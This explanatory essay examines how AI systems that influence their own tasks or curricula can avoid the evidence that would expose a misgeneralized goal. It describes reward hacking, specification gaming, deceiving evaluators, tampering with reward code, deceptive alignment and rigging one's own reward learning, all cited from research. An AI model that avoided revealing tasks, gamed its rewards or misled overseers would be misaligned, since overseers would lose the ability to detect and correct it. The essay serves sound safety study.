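# When AI systems choose their own tasks, can they avoid revealing a wrong goal?

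## What does it mean for an AI system to choose its own tasks while pursuing the wrong goal?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule scores the result with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Training can only correct behaviour on tasks the system attempts, and many AI systems now influence which tasks they attempt. This matters when a system has learned to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, because only some tasks would expose the error.

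*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner of nearly every maze. Two goals therefore fit the training almost equally well: "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner". When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that learned to go to the corner still navigates the maze competently, but to a spot with no cheese.

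If someone else assigns the mazes at random, the mouse will eventually get one with cheese outside the corner. But if the mouse picks its own mazes and tends to pick ones like those that went well before, a corner-seeking mouse will favor mazes with cheese in the corner. It may never encounter cheese anywhere else, and then neither the training procedure nor a person watching would have any evidence that it learned the wrong goal.

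In this example the cheese is the *intended goal*, the one the designers want the system to pursue. The corner is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that calls for the same behaviour on most of the tasks so far. A *wrong goal* is any goal a system pursues that differs from the intended one, whatever the cause. "Pursue" describes only behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, even if it doesn't represent the goal internally or desire it.

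A *distinguishing task* is one on which pursuing the proxy goal does clearly worse by the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an exact version. Write $V(\pi,\theta)$ for the score, by the intended goal, that a behaviour $\pi$ can expect in maze $\theta$. The maze is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if at least one behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal satisfies

$$V(\pi,\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - C.$$

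A maze is non-distinguishing if every behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. These mazes "never offer a training signal" against following the proxy goal perfectly, so adding any number of them to training would not help.

Moving the cheese does not always make a maze distinguishing. If the cheese sits on the only corridor to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse gets it anyway. Whether a maze is distinguishing also depends on the proxy goal. A maze that separates "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner" may not separate "go to the cheese" from "go to the yellow thing". Designers usually don't know which proxy goal their system has picked up, so they can't simply look up the tasks that would reveal it.

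### When the reward is right but the lesson is wrong

The first experimental demonstrations appeared in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The paper's best-known agent played CoinRun, a platform game where its only reward was 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end. Similarly, a maze agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

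In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is correct on the training tasks, but the system learns a proxy goal that fails elsewhere. This differs from ordinary incompetence because the system's skills still work in the new situation.

The agents didn't choose their own levels in either experiment, but one follow-up is relevant to how much harm such a choice could do. Langosco and colleagues retrained the CoinRun agent with randomly placed coins in just 2% of its levels, and its pursuit of the coin improved greatly. Evidently, a few tasks that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one can greatly change what an agent pursues. Varying the goal's location helped less in the maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

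Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in other kinds of system, including the language model Gopher. They showed it ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask the user about. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model would ask what 6 was. The ten examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

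A newer experiment is close to a text version of the cheese maze. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. The rewards were always accurate. On test questions with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B scored 31%, compared with 82% without this training, and picked A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the training does not always have this effect. But accuracy on the training questions could not have shown which models would keep solving the problems, because picking A earned the same score there as solving them.

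### When the reward itself is wrong

*Reward misspecification* is a different failure, in which the reward itself scores some unwanted behaviour as good. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

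The cheese example shows why the difference matters for task choice. Suppose the corner-seeking mouse attempts a maze with a moved cheese during training. If the reward is for cheese, the mouse reaches the corner, earns nothing there, and the training procedure shifts its behaviour a little away from corners. This happens even if nobody knows that the proxy goal exists. Now suppose the designers carelessly wrote a reward for reaching the corner. The mouse gets the full reward at the same empty corner, so the attempt strengthens the error. The attempt helps only if an *overseer*, meaning the people or tools that judge the system's behaviour and can correct it, sees the uneaten cheese.

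OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that followed this course. ChatGPT models had started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and the company traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problems in 76.2% of the audited datasets, so more training on it would have been very unlikely to remove the habit.

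It came to light because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked for the resulting check to include them. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but this did not seem alarming at the time. Months later, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. By the time the company found the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training.

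People watching a system can also miss that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators into approving.

The two failures can also occur together. The goblin reward was wrong, and the model also generalized wrongly from it. The reward applied only under the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points to a more worrying case in which models trained in settings that rewarded flattery and other minor gaming sometimes went on to tamper with the code that set their reward.

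Both problems are likely to occur together in rare situations, because designers write rewards with ordinary cases in mind and distinguishing tasks are often unusual. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose steering training towards distinguishing mazes. They assume the reward is reliable in those mazes, but warn that in practice it may be wrong in precisely those cases.

Further training with a correct reward does not always fully correct a model's behaviour. Mishra and colleagues trained their A-picking models for 200 more steps on shuffled questions. Some returned to near-normal behaviour, while others improved on mathematics but kept choosing A elsewhere. Two training runs of the small Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on a short set of questions from other subjects.

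Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek one object and then, in a second stage, a different one. The agents still preferred the first object's shape or colour after the second stage, even when the new target had neither. But the second-stage mazes in that comparison contained only the new target, so keeping the old preference did not hurt an agent's performance. The result is therefore better evidence that further training can leave a proxy goal intact than that a proxy goal survives training on tasks that distinguish it from the intended goal.

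### How a system comes to influence its tasks

An AI system can choose its own tasks, in the sense used here, without deliberating over the options. The choice depends on the *selection rule*, which is whatever determines which of the available tasks the system attempts. The rule may be ordinary software that an engineer wrote and that the system influences only through its past scores.

During training, a system can influence its *curriculum*, the order and mix of tasks it trains on. In the pipeline behind *Vela* (2026), a language model answers each candidate task four times, and a filter keeps only tasks with a mean score between 0.2 and 0.8. The filter therefore removes any task the model always fails, whatever the reason for the failure. Some language models also write the problems they then train on. An agent that explores a world determines through its movements which situations it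 can learn from, and designers sometimes reward it for visiting new ones.

A deployed agent may pick its next job from a backlog. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude that worked on one program with no coordinating agent. Each copy usually took up the "next most obvious" problem. A system may also include a *router*, a component that decides which model, agent or person handles a task. Willison (2025) quotes an announcement that ChatGPT had begun testing a per-message switch to a different model when conversations became sensitive or emotional. Finally, a system may decline a task outright.

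These arrangements vary widely in how much influence the system has, and most exist for good reasons. A filter that removes hopeless tasks saves computing time, and a router that sends a difficult conversation to a more careful model may well protect the user. Even so, they change the evidence about the system's goal. By contrast, a system that recognised tasks that would reveal its goal and avoided them to protect that goal would be close to what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls deceptive alignment, in which a system knows its goal is unwanted and works against the people who would correct it.

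### Two separate losses

When a selection rule skips a task that would distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one, the learner misses a correction and the overseer misses information. Either can happen without the other, though people tend to conflate them.

Suppose the mouse trains overnight with a correct reward, and the cheese is moved often enough that the mouse loses its habit of going to the corner. By morning the mouse is fine, and the overseer doesn't know anything was ever wrong. That's mostly good, but the overseer also hasn't learned that this kind of training tends to produce corner-seekers, and may use it again with the cheese moved less often.

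In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent still followed it, receiving repeated penalties and doing far worse than if it had moved randomly. The test revealed the wrong goal to the researchers, but training was over, so the penalties didn't change the agent, even though it could observe them.

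Both losses can also occur at once, and a bad reward makes that easier. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update that made ChatGPT too eager to agree with its users had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the reward probably pushed the model further towards agreeing with users. OpenAI did not catch the change in its review before launch, and it named its offline tests of behaviour as a key part of the problem.

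The overseer's loss is the harder of the two to notice, because a run of successes on tasks that don't distinguish between the goals looks the same whichever goal produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that when red-teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws, find no risks, this does not mean that the risks are low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. An overseer who sees only the tasks that a system selected also has limited access, and the tasks left out are not a random sample.

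## How can choosing tasks hide a wrong goal when nothing intends to hide it?

A distinguishing task reveals a wrong goal only if the system attempts it. Call the share of attempted tasks that are distinguishing the *exposure rate*, $s$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that $N$ of them include no distinguishing task at all is

$$(1-s)^N.$$

With an exposure rate of 1% per attempt, the chance that 300 attempts never expose the wrong goal is about 5%. With a rate of 0.1%, it is about 74%. A 95% chance of at least one exposure takes roughly $3/s$ attempts, where $s$ is the exposure rate, or 300 attempts at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

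The exposure rate can be far below the *base rate*, the share of available tasks that are distinguishing. Suppose 1% of the mazes on offer have cheese outside the corner. Suppose also that each of these has a tenth of the *propensity* of an ordinary maze, meaning that the selection rule is a tenth as likely to pick it. With base rate $b$ and propensity ratio $r$, the exposure rate is

$$s=\frac{br}{br+1-b},$$

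or about 0.1% here. Someone who knew only the base rate would expect a 95% chance that the mouse meets moved cheese within 300 mazes. The real chance is about 26%.

One exposure may be enough for an overseer who is watching closely to notice a wrong goal, but training usually needs many to correct it, because each attempt changes the system's behaviour only a little. Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped the CoinRun agent a lot, but in a long training run that is a large number of levels.

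### The conditions for hiding

A selection rule can hide a wrong goal only if it uses something that correlates with whether a task is distinguishing, and if correction comes only from attempted tasks.

This correlation can easily arise by accident. By definition, a system that pursues the proxy goal does badly on a distinguishing task when judged by the intended goal. If the reward is correct, the system will score low on such tasks, so any rule that favours high expected scores will tend to exclude them. Rules based on confidence, time taken or human approval can have the same effect if the unusual tasks are also the ones that the system is unsure about, that take longest, or that people complain about. The rule doesn't have to use any information about goals, and training doesn't have to reward the avoidance itself, although it can.

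If the reward contains the same error as the system's goal, a rule based on scores won't skip these tasks, but attempting them won't correct the system either.

The other condition fails as soon as feedback comes from another source. For example, someone might test the mouse on mazes it didn't pick, or work out how it would have done in them.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a case in which an agent may have tried an option less often because it took more work, although the agent was choosing a method and not a task. The agent was trained to answer questions about spatial relations in images and could call a tool to examine the picture. It used the tool about 20% of the time early on and close to 2% by the 80th training step. Answers without the tool are shorter, but the experiments did not establish why its use collapsed. The drop left the agent with about a tenth as many chances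 to learn when the tool helps. Accuracy rose to 59.2% over the same period, so the problem did not show in the headline score.

When both conditions hold, a feedback loop can form. Each failure in a maze with moved cheese slightly weakens the mouse's habit of going to corners, but it also makes the selection rule less likely to pick another maze of this kind. Whether the mouse loses the habit depends on whether the habit or the selection rule changes faster.

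Suppose, for illustration, that the exposure rate starts at 1% and the mouse needs ten failures to unlearn the corner. If the rate stays at 1%, the ten failures take about 1,000 attempts on average. If each failure halves the rate, the expected wait doubles each time, from 100 attempts to 200, then 400, and so on, and the ten failures take about 102,000 attempts on average.

### The hot stove effect

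Researchers who study human learning call this loop the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Early work assumed that a bad experience leads to complete avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that reduced sampling is enough to produce the effect. A firm that was disappointed by graduates of one university may still hire a few of them, but it has fewer chances to revise its low opinion.

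Denrell's simplest example has two periods. In the first, a learner takes two samples of something whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, it takes ten more samples if the average of the first two was positive, but only one more if it was negative. The learner then averages all its samples. Each sample is unbiased, yet the mean estimate across learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate.

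If a learner's first two samples average +1, they sum to 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, their sum of −2 is spread over only three samples, so the expected estimate is about −0.67. Later samples therefore shrink an early overestimate much more than an early underestimate.

In general, let the learner take $k$ samples first, then $h$ more if their average exceeds a threshold $c$ and $l$ more if it doesn't. For normally distributed payoffs with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, Denrell's result for the expected final average amounts to

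$$E[\bar{x}_2]=-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{kc^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Substituting $k=2$, $h=10$, $l=1$, $c=0$ and $\sigma=1$ gives the −0.141 above. The bias disappears when $h=l$, because the first results then don't affect how much the learner samples. It changes sign when $h<l$, so a learner that samples more after failures than after successes ends up too optimistic.

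The normal distribution isn't essential. For any payoff distribution with mean $u$, if the second sample has size $n(\bar{x}_1)$, then

$$E[\bar{x}_2]=u+k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1,\ \frac{1}{k+n(\bar{x}_1)}\right).$$

The covariance is negative whenever better first results bring more samples.

Negative beliefs can be too common even among learners that account for how few samples they have, instead of taking plain averages. Denrell considers a Bayesian learner, which starts with a correct idea of how payoffs vary across alternatives and gives less weight to small samples. Averaged over many such learners, the beliefs are unbiased. But in a simulation where exactly half of the alternatives had negative true averages, 53.4% of the learners ended up believing that theirs was negative, and 57.7% did when the payoffs were noisier. The average could still be right because the negative beliefs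 rested on fewer samples and were therefore milder.

A wrong goal is harder to fix than the errors in these examples. Denrell's learners hold false beliefs because of bad luck, and a few more samples would probably help. The corner-seeking mouse's low score in mazes with moved cheese is accurate, so more samples would only confirm it. The mouse needs practice in those mazes to change its behaviour, but the accurate low score steers it away from them.

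### How large the bias is in standard algorithms

Computer scientists study the same trade-off in the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A learner faces several machines, or *arms*, each with an unknown average payoff. In each round it pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. It has to balance pulling the arm that looks best against trying the others in case one is better.

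*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that the observed averages in adaptively collected data are biased low for every arm, including the best one, if the selection rule meets two conditions. First, a rule that picks an arm after poor results would also have picked it after better results, other things being equal. Second, when the rule doesn't pick an arm, that arm's results don't affect which other arm it picks. Many common bandit algorithms meet both conditions. The bias is zero only for an arm whose number of pulls doesn't depend on its own results.

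In their smallest example, two arms pay 1 with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and otherwise pay 0. The learner pulls each once, then spends a third pull on whichever did better, with ties going to arm 1. Arm 1 misses its second pull only if it paid 0 and arm 2 paid 1, which happens with probability $(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. In that case its average stays at 0, when a second pull would have raised it to $\mu_1/2$ in expectation. The bias of arm 1 is therefore

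$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2.$$

If both arms pay half the time, the estimate for arm 1 averages 0.4375 and not 0.5.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out how big the bias gets under widely used algorithms. Their main case is UCB1, which adds a bonus to each arm's observed average and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ after $t$ rounds and $n$ pulls of that arm, so an arm's total slowly rises while it isn't being pulled.

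The bias is worst when several arms tie for best, because the algorithm keeps switching between them in response to chance differences in their rewards. Measured in standard errors, the bias shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ over $T$ rounds. Suppose three arms are tied, and a one-sided test is meant to have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that an arm's average reward is lower than it is. The actual error rate is about 6.8% after 1,000 rounds and still about 6.6% after 10,000. More exploration reduces the bias, but halving it roughly quadruples the reward lost by choosing inferior arms.

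These distortions are modest, and in two-sided tests they largely cancel. The number of attempts probably matters more for hiding a wrong goal than the bias in the averages. Under UCB1, the number of pulls of a clearly inferior arm grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only about doubles it. If the tasks that distinguish a wrong goal from the right one look inferior, the system keeps attempting them, but less and less often.

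### An agent too clumsy to find its mistake

The hot stove effect starts with a bad result, but Shah and colleagues built a case in which the learner had no bad result and still stayed away from the situation that would have revealed its wrong goal.

The agent lives on a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees, and it earns a point for each tree it chops. New trees grow faster when more are standing. By the researchers' formula, the chance of a new tree is about 29% when nine remain, 9% when one remains, and one in a million when none do. The agent therefore does best in the long run by sparing trees when they are scarce. It learned continually, in 256 copies of the grid that never reset, so training and use were not separate phases.

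At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grids usually had about ten trees. At that stage, the agent needed to get better at chopping whether the goal was to chop sustainably or to chop as fast as possible. It improved, and its reward climbed.

By the time its reward peaked, the agent was chopping even when only one to three trees remained. Most of the grids lost every tree, and the agent then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to spare the last few trees, and the trees and the reward recovered. By the end it mostly left trees alone when six or fewer were standing and chopped readily when there were seven or more.

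A grid with only a few trees left is a distinguishing situation, and an unskilled agent hardly ever creates one. The agent's lack of skill therefore acted as the selection rule. The agent kept learning throughout, but for a long time nothing in its experience counted against chopping as fast as possible.

Pursuing the proxy goal eventually led the agent straight to the situation that exposed that goal, and the agent recovered. The recovery depended on the one-in-a-million chance of a new tree. When the researchers set the chance to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and never recovered. An overseer would have seen the empty grids and known that something was wrong, but the agent had no trees left to practise on.

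### When choice brings the error out

Choosing tasks can also expose errors, sometimes very efficiently. If a learner overrates an option, it picks that option, sees the actual reward and lowers its estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this *corrective feedback*. The hot stove effect is the opposite case, in which a learner avoids an option it underrates and so doesn't get the evidence that would correct its estimate.

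If the mouse has always found the cheese and has never seen it moved, it may expect to do equally well in every maze. A rule that favours high expected scores will then steer it away from distinguishing mazes only after it has failed one. A rule that favours mazes resembling past successes is worse, because it can prevent even the first attempt.

Trying an overrated option does not always correct the estimate. Kumar and colleagues show this for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action partly from the learner's own estimates of what comes afterwards. If a later estimate is wrong, repeating the earlier action copies the error into the earlier estimate. In their worked example, a small branching tree with rewards only at its ends, the learner passes through the first state every time but reaches any particular end much less often. The errors are therefore in the states it visits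 least. In one experiment, they gave the learner every possible transition but weighted each by how often its current behaviour would produce it. The error fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above zero.

For a purely greedy learner, which never explores on purpose, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found an exact condition that separates success from failure. Their learner has a set of possible models of what each option pays. In each round it adopts the model that best fits its data and takes the option that this model rates highest. Let $f^*$ be the true model, with best option $a^*$. A *decoy* is a wrong model $f_{\text{dec}}$, with favourite option $a_{\text{dec}}$, such that

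$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}})=f^*(a_{\text{dec}})<f^*(a^*).$$

The decoy correctly predicts the reward of the option it ranks highest, but another option is better. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.6 and option B gives 0.9, but the learner's model predicts 0.4 for B. The learner chooses A, receives 0.6 as predicted, and never sees evidence against its model. If it knew that the two rewards had to sum to 1.5, it could infer from A's 0.6 that B gives 0.9, which would rule out the decoy.

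The greedy learner's total losses grow only logarithmically with time unless there is a decoy, in which case it can get stuck on the decoy forever, though the chance of this can be very small. The theorem is about payoffs, not goals, but the corner-seeking mouse is in much the same position. In the mazes it picks, it finds the cheese in the corner, just as it would if going to the corner were the right goal.

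Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails on almost all instances of several standard kinds of bandit problem. When each choice comes with a situation supplied from outside, a greedy learner can succeed without exploring on purpose, provided the situations are varied enough and payoffs depend on them in a simple linear way. With a looser structure, in which results in one situation reveal little about others, greedy learning again fails almost always, even if the situations are varied.

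### When avoidance becomes permanent

The bias in Denrell's averages fades as samples accumulate, provided that the learner keeps sampling. Something similar holds for exposure. If the exposure rate changes over time, so that it is $s_t$ at attempt $t$, the chance of never meeting a distinguishing task is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-s_t),$$

assuming the rates don't depend on earlier draws and never reach 1. This is zero if the rates add up to infinity, and positive otherwise. A rate that falls in proportion to $1/t$ does add up to infinity, so an exposure is certain to come eventually, though perhaps very late. If the rate starts at 1% and shrinks by 1% of its value with each attempt, the rates add up to 1, and the chance of never meeting a distinguishing task is about 37%, no matter how long the system runs.

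If a greedy learner pulls two arms once each, and the better one happens to return 0 while the worse one returns 1, it never tries the better arm again. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias in the estimate for the best of three arms levelled off under a greedy rule but soon vanished under a rule similar to UCB1.

A little exploration does not necessarily prevent this. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a long line of users who each make a few choices between two options and can see all earlier results. Each user explores if that would help with their own remaining choices. If each choice carries even a tiny penalty, there is always some chance that the whole line gives up on the better option after a limited number of tries, even with thousands of users. This holds for any fixed number of choices per user.

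Training can also make a system give up on alternatives sooner. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports on language models trained to play 300-round bandit problems. After training, the models were more likely than the original model to abandon the best arm for the rest of the episode. They also settled on one arm earlier. In a given episode, they chose the best arm either nearly always or very rarely, while the original model usually fell in between.

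Sometimes a lasting ban comes from a written rule, as in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), where one failed attempt to fuse two gems led to an instruction against whole classes of untried fusions. Designers may also want bans to be permanent. The learner in Ameloot (2016), *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, bars an action for good after a single warning signal, with "no second chance". Its set of permitted actions therefore eventually stops changing, and the bans never remove a way of avoiding every signal if one exists. Permanent bans are reasonable for a robot that could damage itself. However, this learner sees only certain features of its situation, so a ban it acquires in one place can also cover places where the action would have been harmless, and it cannot find this out.

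## Can training reward a system for influencing what it learns from?

In the cases so far, a selection rule changed the evidence about a system's goal, but training usually did not reward the system for changing it. Training can do so, because a learner's average score depends both on how well it does each task and on how often it gets that task. If $p(\theta)$ is the share of its tasks that are of kind $\theta$, and $V(\pi,\theta)$ is its expected score on them, the average is

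$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,V(\pi,\theta).$$

Designers want training to raise this average by improving $V$. But if the learner's behaviour affects $p$, the learner can also raise the average by getting easier tasks. Suppose a tenth of the mouse's mazes have cheese outside the corner, and the mouse fails in all of those and succeeds in the rest. Its average is 0.9. To reach 0.99, it could learn to find the cheese in 90% of the mazes it now fails. Or it could keep going to the corner and reduce the share of mazes with cheese elsewhere to 1%. Both changes earn the same average reward, even if the reward for finding cheese is correct.

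Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Distributional shift* is a change over time in the data a system receives, and it is *auto-induced* if the system's own behaviour causes it. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Driving away unpredictable users causes *covariate shift*, a change in who arrives, while changing what the remaining users like causes *concept shift*. A mouse whose behaviour leads to it getting fewer mazes with moved cheese has also caused covariate shift.

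The related field of *performative prediction* studies predictions that change what they predict, and it uses the same two categories. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), gives the example of a hospital triage system that changes which patients arrive but not how their symptoms relate to their illnesses.

Auto-induced shift can be useful. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent them, and when it does, it changes its own inputs.

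### Incentives that training hides

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three often-confused properties of an incentive. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show that behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*, meaning that the learner's training doesn't respond to it, not that the learner is concealing anything.

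The recommender has an incentive to drive some users away whenever others are easier to predict. This incentive stays hidden if training is *myopic*, meaning that it adjusts each prediction using only that prediction's own error, because a more predictable audience helps only with later predictions. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, for instance because working out which articles drive people away is too hard.

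Hiding an incentive is attractive because designers don't have to list every form of manipulation and write a penalty for each. But the protection depends on the training procedure, and changing the procedure can reveal the incentive even if the score stays the same.

When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden from it or the learner was too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

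The first is a prediction problem with two targets. Both average zero, so the best prediction in the current round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target has no randomness in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from it in the next round, where $\sigma^2$ is the first target's usual variance. If $\sigma^2$ is larger than 0.25, a learner that counts future rounds can lower its total error by deliberately making a bad prediction now.

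In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −0.5. Training counts only the current reward, so the agent should defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because it has learned to give up reward now for a better situation later.

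Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained this way often failed both tests, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. The researchers had not changed the reward or the error measure.

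### Why selection reveals the incentive

One reason is that selection can act on reward over a longer period than the training inside it does. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agents according to their reward summed over one or more rounds. The agents sometimes cooperated, but only when the sum covered more than one round.

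Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected after every round. In an example from the paper's appendix, five learners all cooperate at first. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. Two rounds later, both defectors are earning −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, and selection starts replacing the defectors. Each selection used only the latest reward, but that reward depended partly on the learner's previous move, and a learner that defects now probably defected last time too.

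The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, so it averaged the immediate reward of each action. If cooperation and defection were equally common as the previous move, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But when a learner mostly cooperates, its previous move is usually cooperation, so cooperating usually earns 0, and a run of defections lowers the average for defecting. As with the hot stove effect, the learner's own choices determine which results enter its averages.

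In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. Some of these runs still showed the pattern after 50,000 rounds. But the researchers had first given the learner one made-up memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect, so the result shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

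### A simulated news audience

The recommender simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Twenty recommenders, each with its own audience, learned to predict clicks. Showing an article to a user raised that user type's interest in the topic, and the type's use of the service changed in proportion to its interest in the top article. The audience therefore drifted under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether selection increased the drift. In the runs with selection, copies of the more accurate recommenders replaced the less accurate ones every ten steps.

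Over 20 trials, selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of user.

Faster learning alone might have caused faster drift, so it is more informative to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection had shifted their audiences more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could pick up the revealed incentive. The pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

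To try to prevent this, the researchers used *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its situation, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. This raises a competitor's score, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. In the two small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and selection after every round. With context swapping, no Q-learning run settled on cooperation.

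In the recommender simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift under selection, and without selection it mainly hindered learning. The audiences become more different over time, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for the next. The method also needs several similar environments that don't affect each other, which a service with a single body of users may not have.

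### Asking what the goal should be

A learner may also influence the evidence about what its goal should be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function from people while acting to maximise it.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer becomes the child's goal. The child's only decision is which parent to ask. The banker goal is easier to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10, while the doctor goal gives 1. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes the parents would say.

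| What the child believes | Expected pay from asking the mother | Expected pay from asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine which goal is right, and the agent's actions only help it find out. If the parents agree, for example, the agent learns the same fact whichever one it asks.

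A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't push the result in any direction on average. Write $h$ for a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and $P(R\mid h)$ for the probability that this history makes $R$ the agent's reward function. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every way of acting $\pi$, and remains so from any later point in the history. Otherwise, it is *riggable*.

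If a separate coin flip determines each parent's answer, the child has a 50% chance of getting the banker goal whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But no prior fact determines which goal is right. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child's choice of parent decides its goal, even though the child doesn't know which parent would give which answer.

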